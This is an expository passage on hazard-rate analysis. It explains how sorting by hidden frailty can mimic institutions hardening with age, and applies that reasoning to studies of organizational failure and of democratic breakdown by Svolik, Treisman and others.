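A rising group hazard is more informative than a falling one. Sorting pulls the group hazard down with age, so a mixture of constant hazards can never produce a rise. If the hazard rises and there are no period effects, at least some members must be weakening. Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, reach a similar conclusion for a widely used statistical model. When researchers leave out characteristics that affect survival, the estimated hazard rises too slowly with age or falls too fast. Such studies are therefore likely to overstate how much institutions harden and understate how much they wear out.

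Economists met this problem in research on unemployment. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job in the next month, either because unemployment itself harms their chances or because the most employable find jobs first. Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that the two effects could not be distinguished in what is now the standard model, where a person's hazard is the product of three terms:

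h = v × λ(t) × φ(x).

Here v is the person's frailty, λ(t) is the shared effect of time, and φ(x) is the effect of measured characteristics such as education. In *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, Elbers and Ridder (1982) showed that the effects of frailty and time can be separated after all if the data include such characteristics. As Heckman and Taber explain, the proof also assumes that average frailty is finite and that frailty is unrelated to the measured characteristics.

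The answer depends on the assumption that average frailty is finite. Heckman and Taber describe a group whose members all have falling Weibull hazards and whose average frailty is finite. A group with constant individual hazards and infinite average frailty would have exactly the same survival curves, even with measured characteristics in the data. An infinite average requires some members with hazards so high that they disappear almost at once. Few historical records would include an institution that lasted a week, so the assumption concerns the earliest part of life, which researchers are least able to observe.

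Heckman and Singer (1984) showed in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* that a researcher can replace the assumption of a finite average with one about how common extremely fragile members are. The researcher can also do without measured characteristics by assuming that each member's hazard belongs to a known family of curves, such as the Weibull, but this assumes part of what the researcher wanted to find out.

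Even when the question can be answered in principle, there may not be enough data to answer it. Heckman and Taber report that in the Weibull model, under weak assumptions about frailty, the error in the estimated shape parameter shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of cases. To halve the error, someone with 100 cases would need 10,000. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, eight times as many cases might be enough, but few kinds of institution are numerous enough even for that.

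### Tests that can tell hardening from sorting

The table compares two explanations for the government agencies' group curve. In one, each agency is either fragile or sturdy and never changes. In the other, the agencies are all alike, and each one's hazard falls from 5.5% to 1.6% over 30 years because it is getting older. Both explanations produce the same group curve, but they make other predictions that differ, so further evidence can separate them.

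| What the researcher measures | Agencies differ but never change | Agencies are alike and harden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a unit's second spell lasts ten years, if its first lasted 30 | 87% | 64% |
| Hazard ratio at age 20 for a trait that doubles every agency's hazard | 1.1 | 2 |
| Hazard at age 11, after a crisis that packs 20 years of risk into one year | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Hazard at age 10, after a ten-year ban on closures | 5.5% | 3.6% |

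If a unit starts a new spell after each ending, its age resets but its frailty carries over. A long first spell then predicts a long second one only if units differ. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan 2000, reprinted from 1963) examines repeated failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet airplanes. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall with time since the last failure. Each airplane's own failure rate was constant, and the apparent improvement came from mixing airplanes with different rates.

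Honoré (1993), in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells*, proved that repeated spells remove the need for assumptions about the average or the extremes of frailty, provided that the length of one spell does not itself affect the next. That may not hold for a country with a series of constitutions, because judges who spent decades defending one may be better at defending its successor. The result also doesn't help with the many institutions that have only one spell.

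Repeated spells can also test the standard model. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used pairs of spells from labour-market and price-change data, and rejected the assumption that the effects of frailty and time multiply. Some institutions may harden while others weaken, and a model with one age pattern for all of them cannot describe that.

If a measured trait doubles every agency's hazard, it also removes fragile agencies faster. The surviving agencies with the trait are therefore sturdier in other respects, on average, than those without it, and the gap in hazard between the two groups narrows. At later ages, the group with the trait sometimes even appears safer. Vaupel and Yashin suggest treating such convergences and crossovers as clues to hidden differences in frailty. But the gap would also narrow if the trait mattered less as agencies aged.

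Researchers also need to choose which characteristics to adjust for. Adjusting for an agency's budget at founding helps remove initial differences. But if agencies become harder to close because their budgets grow as they age, adjusting for the present budget may remove the hardening itself.

A characteristic that changes partway through life is especially useful. Suppose some fifteen-year-old agencies lose a legal protection while otherwise similar ones keep it. Sorting has affected both groups equally until then because they have had the same history, so the difference between their hazards immediately afterwards measures the effect of the protection before sorting can distort it. Heckman and Taber describe a theorem of Honoré's that uses such changes to separate the effects of frailty from those of age without assuming that average frailty is finite.

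A crisis can help distinguish sorting from hardening through age alone, because sorting depends on how much danger a group has faced rather than how much time has passed. A crisis that packs 20 years of risk into one year therefore leaves a mixed group as sturdy as 20 normal years would. If all the agencies are alike, the crisis closes many of them but does not change the hazard of the rest. To use this test, a researcher has to know roughly how large the crisis was.

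The survivors of a crisis may also be safer because they learned from it. A shock that strains agencies but closes none would help distinguish learning from sorting, since it cannot have removed the fragile ones. If the strained agencies' hazard then falls relative to that of similar agencies that escaped the shock, sorting is not the reason.

Protection prevents this apparent hardening. During a ban on closures, as during the ten-year bar on repealing a rule, fragile members stay in the group, so a mixed group has the same hazard rate when the ban ends as a new one. Vaupel and Yashin describe a medical equivalent, in which death rates among adults can rise when doctors save more frail children, although no adult's own risk has increased.

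Even a randomized experiment can mislead if researchers look only at hazards. Suppose a reform halves the hazard of fragile agencies to 5% and does nothing for sturdy ones, and the government applies it to 1,000 agencies chosen at random. At first, their group hazard is 3%, compared with 5.5% for agencies without the reform. By age 30, it is 1.9%, compared with 1.6%, because 112 fragile agencies are still open with the reform and only 25 would be without it. The reform now looks harmful, though it has harmed no agency. Vaupel and Yashin warn of a similar error, in which an experimenter concludes that a treatment's benefit has worn off. Researchers can avoid the mistake by comparing the shares that survive, since 48% of the reformed agencies are still open at age 30, against 40% of the others.

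When an institution has only one lifespan to study, the best test may be for a historian to check whether its staff, contracts or allies grew over time or were there from the start. The records of agencies that closed are as important as those of the survivors. If the survivors already had more allies in their first year, sorting probably explains at least part of the decline in the hazard rate. Hardening is more plausible if the two groups started out alike and each gained allies with every year of operation. This inference also requires that agencies with more allies are harder to close and that new agencies were not gaining the same support over those years.

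## Are older organizations less likely to fail?

Sociologists have compared the failure rates of young and old organizations since the early 1980s. Most started from the liability of newness, the hypothesis that young organizations fail at higher rates than old ones. Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea in *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe 2000, first published in 1965). He defined organizations as bodies, such as armies and political parties, that operate continuously and have fairly specific purposes. This excludes families, whole societies and a candidate's campaign committee.

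### Unlearned roles, strangers and missing clients

Singh and Lumsden (1990) explain in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* that some of Stinchcombe's reasons are internal to the organization and others external. Internally, people in a new organization have to learn roles that nobody has held before, and coordinating those roles takes time and effort. The first nurse at a new kind of clinic, for example, has to help work out how it runs, while a nurse who joins an old hospital can ask a colleague. The staff are also often strangers who don't yet know whether they can rely on each other. Externally, the organization has to win clients from established competitors that those clients already know.

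All of these problems should ease as the organization gets older. If they are what makes new organizations fail, then surviving the early years really does lower the hazard, which is hardening in the strict sense. But time alone wouldn't be enough, because an organization that never settled who does what would be no safer as it aged.

Freeman, Carroll and Hannan published the best-known early test in 1983. They studied American labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers, and separated organizations that dissolved from those that merged into another. Death rates fell with age in all three groups, although the pattern depended on how the organizations ended. The effect of age remained after adjusting for size, which could otherwise have explained it because young organizations tend to be small and small ones die more often.

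Singh and Lumsden concluded in 1990 that most of the evidence supported the liability of newness, but they listed frailty as a rival explanation. They also reported that Hannan, in a later analysis, still found that failure rates fell with age after allowing for unobserved differences between organizations. This makes it less likely that the decline arises only because frail organizations fail first, although such analyses depend on assumptions about frailty.

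### A honeymoon before the danger

Other researchers found that the hazard first rises and then falls. Brüderl and Schüssler reported this pattern in 1990 among firms registered with the chamber of commerce in Munich, and called it the liability of adolescence. Fichman and Levinthal called the early safe period a honeymoon. New organizations start with a stock of money and goodwill, and few close while it lasts. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, cites an estimate that over half of internet startups would run out of capital within two years.

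This produces a peak in a simple model where a firm's capital goes up and down at random and the firm closes when its capital reaches zero. If the firm starts with twice a typical year's gain or loss, its hazard is almost zero in the first weeks and rises to an annual rate of about 4% at six months. It peaks at about 13% after a year and a half, then falls to about 4% by the tenth year. If the founders start with twice as much capital, the peak comes after six years and is only about 3%.

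This is Taleb's random walk with an absorbing barrier, followed from its start. As in his model, the survivors were lucky and learned nothing, so a hazard rate that falls after adolescence is poor evidence that organizations grow more durable with age.

Ruef explains the delay differently. The early hazard may be low because nothing has tested the venture yet. Many new ventures take months or even years to hire staff, attract supporters or deliver a first product, and each of these steps can expose a weakness in the plan. If ventures fail because they run out of money, giving a founder extra money on the first day should postpone the peak in the hazard. If late tests cause the failures, the peak should stay where it is unless the founder also puts off the tests.

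Ruef also expects the early danger to vary by type of organization. Trade associations often need little money and can work from a member's office. Founding one therefore disrupts very little, and its hazard may decline only modestly with age. High-technology startups depend on large funding rounds and product launches, and investors may abandon them at the first sign of weakness.

### The months before registration

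Researchers who disagree about the risk of failure in a firm's first months often also disagree about when a firm begins. Most studies use public registers, which miss the months that many founders spend working on a business before they register it. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, instead used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business. Interviewers then returned to these founders every year until 2011.

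Yang and Aldrich analysed 1,030 of these ventures. They measured how long each one lasted from when the founders began work to the month they gave up. They also corrected for left truncation, since some ventures were already months or years old at the first interview.

The hazard was highest at the start, at 3.1% a month (elsewhere the paper gives the highest rate as 2.6%), so there was no "honeymoon" period of low risk. It fell to 1.5% by the fortieth month. The hazard among Brüderl and Schüssler's registered firms in Munich never rose above 1.8% a month.

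We can estimate how much a register would miss by drawing a smooth curve through the American figures. One such curve gives a monthly hazard of 1.24/(40 + t), where t is the venture's age in months, which implies that about 28% of ventures end within a year. A register that lists businesses only after their first year would omit them, and the highest hazard in its records would be 2.4% a month instead of 3.1%.

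Missing months cannot explain the whole disagreement, however. If the hazard fell from the start, it would still be falling after the missing months, but in Munich it rose first. Perhaps founders tend to register once they have money and a workable plan, so the honeymoon begins at registration. Differences between Germany in the 1980s and the United States after 2005 may also matter.

It is also unclear whether all 1,030 ventures were organizations. The study counts a planned café as a failure if its founder drops the idea after three months, but Stinchcombe's definition requires an organization to operate continuously, and this café never opened. Yang and Aldrich reply that Stinchcombe was concerned with founding itself, including the stage when people gather resources and assess competitors. Their figures are appropriate for someone deciding whether to start a business, but overstate the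 risk to a business that has just opened.

The study also gives some support to hardening. Few founding conditions lowered the risk of failure, but what founders did afterwards mattered a great deal. Ventures lasted longer if their founders kept raising money, established routines and made the business visible to outsiders, for example by joining a trade association. This held after Yang and Aldrich adjusted for revenue and profit. But founders know things about their prospects that a survey doesn't record, and those who expect to succeed have more reason to invest and hire an accountant. Sorting alone could also produce the falling hazard, since 1.24/(40 + t) is the overall hazard when each venture's own hazard is constant and those hazards follow a gamma distribution across ventures.

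### Structural inertia and resetting the clock

Hannan and Freeman gave another reason in 1984 for expecting older organizations to be safer. They argued, as Singh and Lumsden explain, that modern societies favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. This requires a structure that members can reproduce day after day, which becomes easier with age as members learn their jobs and outsiders get used to dealing with the organization. But such a structure is also hard to change. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance structural inertia, and in their theory it accompanies a falling hazard.

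A major reorganization should then be dangerous, because it throws away the routines that made the organization reliable. Suppose an organization's yearly hazard at age t is 1/(10 + t), which falls from 10% at founding to 2.5% at age 30. It has an 80% chance of surviving from 30 to 40. If a reorganization at 30 returns it to the start of this curve, that chance drops to 50%.

Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett tested this in 1993 with the histories of Finnish newspapers. They found that change reset the clock, raising a newspaper's risk of failure above what it would have been without the change. This finding is more useful than another falling hazard curve because sorting alone would not produce it. If old newspapers were safe only because the fragile ones had already closed, changing format or content would not make the survivors more likely to fail. The increase suggests that older papers had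 built up something protective and lost it when they changed.

But editors have more reason to try a new format when their paper's circulation is collapsing, and some of those papers would have closed whether or not they changed. The most convincing study would compare papers in similar trouble, only some of which changed.

The kind of change probably matters too. Ruef, following Hannan and Freeman, expects a mature organization to run a greater risk when it changes its goals than when it updates its technology or products. He also notes that a change can raise the hazard while people adjust to it and lower the hazard afterwards. Even if a change makes an organization as vulnerable as a new one, the hazard starts to fall again with time, and an organization that survives the disruption may end up better suited to its circumstances than one that never changed.

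### Rigid organizations and outdated designs

Inertia can eventually become a weakness. Researchers have described two ways in which old organizations might become more likely to fail.

The liability of senescence refers to deterioration within an organization, as it accumulates rules, sunk costs and entrenched leaders that make it less effective even if nothing outside has changed. The liability of obsolescence refers to a growing mismatch between an organization and its surroundings. The organization may work as well as ever, but inertia has preserved a design its founders chose for conditions that have since changed. Daepp and colleagues cite Sørensen and Stuart's argument that firms can become more competent and more vulnerable at the same time, because specializing in one set of conditions leaves a firm exposed when those conditions shift.

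In 1994, Barron, West and Hannan found that the hazard of failure among credit unions in New York City rose with age once they took size into account. Older credit unions tended to be larger, and larger ones were less likely to fail, so the benefits of growth had partly hidden the effect of age. This result and the one from 1983 show why it matters whether a researcher compares all old organizations with all young ones or only old and young organizations of the same size.

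A hazard that rises with age could reflect either senescence or obsolescence. Ruef points out that only senescence would cause decline in a static environment. Few real environments are static, but some change faster than others, which allows a comparison between organizations of the same age. If one group of 30-year-old organizations has lived through a technological upheaval and another has not, obsolescence predicts a higher hazard for the first group, while senescence predicts no difference. Cutting back rules may rescue a senescent organization, but an obsolescent one needs a new design, and adopting one may return its hazard to that of a new organization.

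### Communes and their templates

*Paradise Lost?* (2009) separates the age of an organization from the age of its design, using the records of American communes from 1609 to 1965. Many communes followed a design that earlier communes had used. A commune founded in 1850 on a design first tried in 1800 would be new, but its design would be 50 years old. Suppose another commune was founded on the same day with an untried design. The two communes would be the same age in any given year, so comparing them would show whether an old design is an advantage or a handicap.

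The study tests four processes together. Maturation lowers a commune's hazard as its members learn to run it, and senescence raises the hazard as the commune becomes rigid. Legitimation lowers the hazard of every commune that uses a template as the template becomes familiar and accepted, and obsolescence raises it as the template falls out of date. The evidence was strong for maturation, senescence and legitimation, but weaker for obsolescence and for the idea that a changing environment made obsolescence worse.

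Communes could both mature and decline because the two processes can act at different speeds. For example, if the risk from inexperience started at 10% a year and shrank by about a fifth every year, while rigidity added 0.2 percentage points for each year of age, the total hazard would fall to 3.4% by age ten, reach its lowest point soon afterwards, and be back up to 6% at age 30. A researcher with records of only the first decade would report a liability of newness, while one whose records began at age 15 would find only senescence. Some of the disagreement between studies may simply come from the range of ages they cover.

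The result for templates implies that founders can make a new organization somewhat safer by copying an established design. But the result could also reflect sorting, this time among templates rather than organizations. People stop copying designs that fail, so the templates still in use after 50 years may have been the better ones all along. Legitimation and sorting would both make an old template a good choice for a founder, but only legitimation implies that a poor template would improve if enough people kept using it.

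### Competition at founding

In 2011 Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos proposed a single model that could produce several of these patterns, depending on how strong competition is when an organization starts. The example of the firm with randomly changing capital is far simpler than their model, but it gives a rough idea of why competition could matter so much.

In the earlier example, the firm's gains and losses balanced out on average. The hazard follows a different path if the firm tends to lose or gain money, even with the same starting capital and the same randomness. If strong rivals make firms lose an average of half a typical year's fluctuation every year, most fail early, and the survivors' hazard eventually approaches 12.5% a year and stays near that level however old they get. If rivals are weak and firms gain the same amount on average, about 86% never fail, and the hazard peaks early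 and then falls towards zero as the other 14% drop out.

Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos later concluded that earlier attempts at a unified theory, including the one they were building on, had not dealt properly with obsolescence. In their new model, presented in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age Dependence in Organizational Life Chances* (2015), an audience's tastes can drift away from what an organization offers. In the simple example, a firm that gains capital in its early years would begin to lose it once customers wanted something else, so its hazard would fall for years and then rise.

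In these models, one process can produce patterns of newness, adolescence or obsolescence, depending on the circumstances, so the three need not be competing laws. We can't learn from the models how common each set of circumstances is.

### Listed companies

Daepp and colleagues found that firms' hazard was roughly constant with age, which appears to fit none of these patterns. The result does not seem to come from counting mergers together with other endings, because the hazard was also roughly constant when the researchers separated them. Coad, whom they cite, describes the various liabilities as small deviations at the ends of an otherwise nearly constant curve. Other researchers have found much the same among Italian, Spanish and French firms.

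The difference arises partly because Daepp and colleagues measure a company's age from when it first reports sales in a database of publicly traded firms. By then it has usually survived the dangerous early years and has just raised money from investors, so it may be entering a second period of low risk. Fewer companies disappeared in the first few years after entry than a constant hazard would imply, as the adolescence hypothesis predicts.

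The curve also deviates at its other end. To fit the data well, the researchers had to let it level off, with 7.5% of companies never disappearing. Taken literally, this curve has a hazard of 6.8% a year at entry, 4.2% at age 30 and 1.7% at age 50. That would be a large fall, but few companies in the data are that old, and the curve levels off partly because observation stopped in 2009. Another problem is that almost no company leaves in the database's first 20 years, probably because its compilers left out many that had already failed.

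A constant hazard is harder to reconcile with the existence of very old companies. At 10% a year, a round figure that Daepp and colleagues use, about 45 companies in a million would reach the age of 100. Even among 100 million companies, probably none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are older than that, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 until 2006. Either some companies start with a much lower hazard than others, or the hazard falls at ages that the database doesn't cover.

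Companies that were larger at entry lasted longer, so hazard differed across companies in this group. Sorting alone would therefore have made the group's hazard fall. To the extent that it stays flat, something must be offsetting the sorting, and one possibility is that individual companies weaken slowly as they age.

Richmond and Roehner (2022) used different data and reached a different conclusion in *On the Mortality of Companies*. They argue that company mortality resembles human mortality, falling until about age 20 to 30 and then rising exponentially. In their explanation, a young company can fail because one department fails, while a mature company can usually compensate until all of its departments have deteriorated.

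The evidence for the early fall in the hazard is good. The hazard falls with age both in yearly cohorts of over 500,000 American companies founded since 1994 and in older figures for 1947 to 1954, where it falls more steeply. This is compatible with the results for listed companies, most of which would have passed through the steep early fall before listing.

The evidence for the later rise is much weaker. Richmond and Roehner took the 100 large companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index when it began in 1984 and used only the 53 that were missing from it in 2021. A sample limited to companies that have ended will show a rising hazard even if the true hazard is constant. For example, if companies founded 250 years ago had a constant hazard of 1% a year, those that have since closed would show an apparent hazard of 1.2% at age 50, 2.5% at age 200 and more than 10% at age 240, because all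 of them had to close by age 250. The British companies had different founding dates, so the distortion would not follow this curve exactly, but it runs in the same direction and could account for much of the rise.

### Where each pattern is likely

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they start the clock at different points and follow organizations over different ages.

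| Situation | Likely hazard | Where researchers found it | Is it evidence of hardening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders have just begun work | High, then falling | American ventures | Some, but sorting fits too |
| A firm has registered with money in hand | Rises, then falls | Munich firms | Little, since luck can cause the fall |
| A company has joined the stock market | Roughly constant for decades | North American listed companies | No |
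| An established organization makes a major change | Jumps, then may fall again | Finnish newspapers | Yes, if troubled papers were not the main ones to change |
| An old organization has become rigid | Rises | New York credit unions, communes | No, the organization weakens |
| An old design no longer suits its surroundings | Rises | Communes, but with weak support | No, the fit gets worse |

The case that organizations become less likely to fail as they age is strongest for the first few years, when people are still learning their roles and finding clients. After that, the safest assumption for an ordinary company is that surviving another year barely changes its risk of failure. Size, competitors and how far their markets have moved since they were founded are better guides than age when comparing a 20-year-old firm with a 40-year-old one.

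Most of these organizations had to keep attracting customers, readers or members, and many failed because they could not. Governments have a guaranteed income from taxes and usually end through coups, wars or constitutional change, so there is no reason to expect their hazard rates to change with age in the same way. Stinchcombe's definition of an organization excluded whole societies, and the hazard rate for political regimes has to be estimated from the records of regimes.

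## Are older democracies safe from breakdown?

Democracies that have lasted fifty years break down far less often than those that have lasted five. Political scientists call the process of becoming this safe "consolidation", and they disagree about whether age contributes to it.

Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues studied regimes between 1950 and 1990 in *Democracy and Development* (2000) and found that a democracy's age made no difference to its risk of breakdown after controlling for national income. Svolik did find an effect of age in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008), but in his model growing older never turns a fragile democracy into a consolidated one.

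### Income and age

Poor democracies tend to fail early, so those that survive fifty years are mostly rich. The same sorting lowered the hazard of the mixed group of government agencies, but here researchers can measure income and adjust for it. If a country grows richer because its democracy is stable, however, adjusting for income may also remove part of the effect of age itself.

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, shows how well breakdown can be forecast without knowing a democracy's age. He used four ratings of the world's governments. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 and treats 6 or more as democratic. Freedom House, a non-governmental organization, rates them "free", "partly free" or "not free". Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, combines the judgements of several thousand experts. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records whether a country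 meets certain tests, such as holding competitive elections in which almost all adults can vote.

Treisman fitted a model to data up to 1999, using only income and the administrative capacity of the state, and then predicted how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. The model predicted 22 failures on Polity's definition, and 22 occurred. It was also close for Freedom House (24 predicted, 22 actual) and the Lexical Index (30 predicted, 31 actual), but not for V-Dem (19 predicted, 40 actual).

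On three of the four ratings, then, age was not needed to predict the total, but it may still help predict which democracies break down. When Treisman added years of democracy to a model that included income, longer experience of democracy was associated with a lower risk of breakdown on all four ratings.

### Democracies that were never at risk

A simple Weibull curve treats every democracy as at risk, so it cannot show whether some of them are secure from the start.

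Svolik's 2008 study instead used a split-population model, in which a share c of democracies is consolidated and cannot revert. The rest have a Weibull hazard. The probability that a democracy lasts beyond age t is

S(t) = c + (1 − c)·exp(−(λt)^p).

A democracy that has reverted must have been at risk. One that survives may be consolidated, or at risk but not yet reverted, and the formula adds the probabilities of these two cases. Suppose that 40% of democracies are consolidated, that half of the others revert by year 15, and that those others have a shape parameter of 1.25, so their hazard rises with age.

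The table shows how the hazards would then develop.

| Age | Hazard of a democracy at risk | Share of survivors that are consolidated | Hazard of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% a year | 41% | 1.7% a year |
| 10 | 5.2% a year | 50% | 2.6% a year |
| 20 | 6.2% a year | 64% | 2.2% a year |
| 30 | 6.9% a year | 78% | 1.5% a year |
| 50 | 7.8% a year | 94% | 0.5% a year |

In this example, the group becomes much safer after its first decade, but no individual democracy does. Each one is either consolidated or fragile from its first day, so old age is evidence that a democracy is consolidated but doesn't make it so. If a foreign guarantor protected a fragile democracy for twenty years and then left, that democracy would be more likely to fail in the following year than when it was founded.

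Svolik found that whether a democracy is consolidated depends partly on the country's level of development, its type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that came before. Among democracies at risk, these conditions do not affect when a reversal comes, but recessions do.

"Consolidated" democracies may not be completely immune to breakdown. If their hazard were 0.1% a year, 95% of them would survive for fifty years, and they would be hard to distinguish in the historical record from democracies with no risk at all. Yet only 61% would survive for five centuries. Any estimate of how the hazard changes with age among the other democracies also depends on the assumption that there are exactly two kinds of democracy.

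Some democracies also fail late. In the model, these must have been fragile all along and unusually lucky to last. Treisman reports that, according to the Lexical Index, Venezuela's democracy ended in 2008 at the age of 51. In the example above, only about 4% of democracies at risk would last that long. Venezuela may have been one of them, or its democracy may have been secure for decades and then stopped being secure, which the model's assumptions rule out.

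### Coups and elected incumbents

Venezuela's democracy broke down when an elected president, Hugo Chávez, gradually took control of the institutions that were supposed to restrain him, not through a military coup. In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) found that new democracies become less vulnerable to military coups as they age, but no less vulnerable to takeovers by elected incumbents.

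This later study uses a change-point model to test whether the hazard drops sharply at some age. Svolik counts a democracy as consolidated only if the drop is large, lasting and statistically significant. In Treisman's summary of the result, the odds of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years.

Unlike the 2008 model, this one allows for hardening, because a democracy can consolidate during its life. Sorting usually lowers a group's hazard gradually, so a sudden drop would be harder to explain by sorting. But so few democracies fail at advanced ages that a sudden drop is hard to tell from a gradual one. Sorting could also lower the hazard of coups alone, if the fragile democracies are those whose armies are used to intervening in politics.

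A democracy may become safer from coups as it ages because more of its officers have served only under civilian governments. A coup also needs other units to join in, and soldiers who have never seen one succeed have less reason to expect that others will join. These changes would do little to restrain an elected president, who already commands the police and appoints judges. Each election may also bring in someone new who is willing to abuse those powers. If so, the risk of a takeover by an elected president would stay about the same as the democracy aged.

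Suppose the risk of a coup is 3% a year for the first twenty years and 0.3% after that, while the risk of an incumbent takeover stays at 1%. The total hazard falls from 4% to 1.3%, which looks like consolidation. But a twenty-year-old democracy would have only a 52% chance of lasting another fifty years, compared with 86% if coups were the only danger.

Coups have also become rarer everywhere, which is a period effect. Treisman classified how each democracy ended and found that coups accounted for 44% of breakdowns in Polity's records, which go back to the early nineteenth century. In Freedom House's records, which begin in 1972, coups accounted for 23% and incumbents for 76%. He attributes the shift to a steep fall in coups, with no historically unusual rise in takeovers by incumbents.

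Treisman's estimates do not fully support Svolik's contrast between coups and takeovers by incumbents. In the Polity data, democracies with longer experience had a lower risk of both. In the Freedom House data, longer experience was associated with fewer takeovers but had no clear effect on coups, the reverse of what Svolik found. In the Lexical Index data, neither effect was statistically clear. The two studies use different definitions and periods, so these results do not overturn Svolik's, but the claim that age gives no protection against incumbents is less secure than the claim that old democracies rarely suffer coups.

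### Does practice make a democracy stronger?

If a democracy does become more durable with age, something about living under it must make it harder to end. A common suggestion is that citizens become attached to democracy through everyday experience and then resist leaders who threaten it.

Christopher Claassen tested the link between public attitudes and democracy by combining questions from many international surveys conducted between 1988 and 2017. On average, a country's V-Dem democracy score fell after public support for democracy weakened. Treisman separated the countries by type and found this effect among electoral democracies, which hold free elections but have weaker courts and legislatures. Among liberal democracies, which also have strong checks on the executive, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. Public support in these countries rose between 2011 and 2017, while the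 quality of their democracy declined.

Citizens' attachment may therefore do little to stop an established democracy from getting worse. It might still prevent the final breakdown, but this has seldom been tested in liberal democracies.

Countries that have had several democracies offer another test for hardening. Argentina's democracy broke down in 1951, 1962, 1966 and 1976, and its age reset to zero each time. Using the Polity data, Treisman estimated that each earlier breakdown multiplies the current hazard by about 4.4, after adjusting for income and other characteristics. The estimate was 2.9 with V-Dem's data, and the other two ratings showed no clear effect.

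Lasting differences between countries would produce this pattern, just as differences between airplanes explained the repeated failures of their air-conditioning. But unlike an air-conditioning failure, a successful coup shows later plotters how to carry one out, so the first breakdown may itself cause the second. Repeated spells of democracy therefore can't cleanly separate sorting from hardening.

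### The estimated risk in a rich, old democracy

Treisman used his models to estimate the chance that democracy would fail in the United States, from data ending in 2018 or soon after. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean over 50 years if the risk stayed the same.

| Rating | What counts as failure | Age of US democracy in 2018 | Estimated hazard | Chance of failure within 50 years |
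|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Score falls below 6 | 218 years | 0.04% a year | 2% |
| V-Dem | Country becomes an autocracy | 98 years | 0.07% a year | 3% |
| Freedom House | Country is no longer "free" | 98 years (V-Dem's figure) | 0.6% a year | 26% |
| Lexical Index | Competitive elections end | 219 years | 0.00002% a year | 0.001% |

All four annual figures are low, but the highest is 30,000 times the lowest, partly because Freedom House's category is easier to leave. An annual risk of 0.6% also adds up over time, and would give a democracy about an even chance of losing its "free" rating within 115 years.

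The statistical model probably explains more of the spread. Its Weibull curve already allows the hazard to change with a democracy's age, and Treisman added the logarithm of years of democracy as a separate variable. These two measures overlap so much that the model can't reliably separate their effects. Doubling the years of democracy lowers the hazard by about 27% in the Freedom House version, 83% in the Polity version, and a factor of more than a billion in the Lexical Index version. The forecasts may still be useful, because an error in one estimated effect can offset an error in the other, but these coefficients aren't a reliable measure of how much age matters. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

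The age of American democracy also depends on the definition. Polity's definition makes it well over a century old by the 1930s, but V-Dem counts the United States as a democracy only from 1921, after women had gained the vote. By V-Dem's definition, it was a young democracy in a deep depression in the 1930s, and Treisman's V-Dem model puts its risk of breakdown then as high as one in eight.

Treisman also presents evidence that doesn't rely on a fitted curve. Leaving aside foreign occupation, he found that no democracy had failed after more than 52 years or with an income above about $26,000 a head. The oldest to fail on Polity's definition was Greece in 1915. Almost three-quarters of the breakdowns in Polity's data happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 a head.

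Even so, if old democracies had a combined 1,000 years without a breakdown, their true hazard could be as high as 0.3% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about a quarter of them would break down within a century. The upper limit could be even higher, because many of these countries are neighbours and allies that prospered in the same decades, so their survival records are not independent.

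Leaving out foreign occupation also removes one of the main ways rich democracies have ended. Germany's invasions in 1940 ended democratic rule in Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. These defeats are poor evidence that the countries' institutions were weak, but an estimate of how long a democracy will last has to include the risk of conquest.

### Once a decline has begun

A democracy can take years to break down and may recover along the way. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates the risk that a democracy begins a substantial decline from the risk that the decline ends in autocracy.

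They identified declines with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. A decline starts when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The decline ends when the score recovers clearly or stops falling for several years.

Between 1900 and 2019, democracies entered 96 such declines. Of these, 65 ended in breakdown, 19 ended without it, and 12 were still unresolved. Of the resolved cases, 77% ended in breakdown.

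The result is alarming, but 77% is not the chance that a democracy showing the first signs of trouble will collapse. A country that loses 0.06 and then recovers is not counted, so many of the easiest recoveries are missing. And a fall of 0.10 can turn a democracy into an autocracy if it starts near the line between them, but would leave a country near the top of the scale well inside the democratic range.

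Boese and colleagues measured how much democratic experience a country had accumulated over its history, which is close to its age as a democracy. Countries with more experience were not significantly less likely to be in a decline, but their declines were less likely to end in breakdown. Rich democracies seldom entered a decline, but once one was under way, being rich made no clear difference to how it ended.

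If experience works this way, a long democratic history does more to slow a decline than to prevent one. But there are other explanations. Countries with long democratic histories probably start with higher scores and so have further to fall, and the researchers did not adjust for the starting score. They did adjust for how strongly courts and legislatures restrain the executive. If experience protects a democracy by strengthening those institutions, that adjustment would hide part of experience's effect on whether a decline begins.

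Courts mattered in both stages. Strong legislatures were also associated with a lower chance of decline, but had no clear effect on the outcome once decline had begun. Boese and colleagues suggest that a leader may already have made the legislature ineffective by then, leaving the courts as the last defence.

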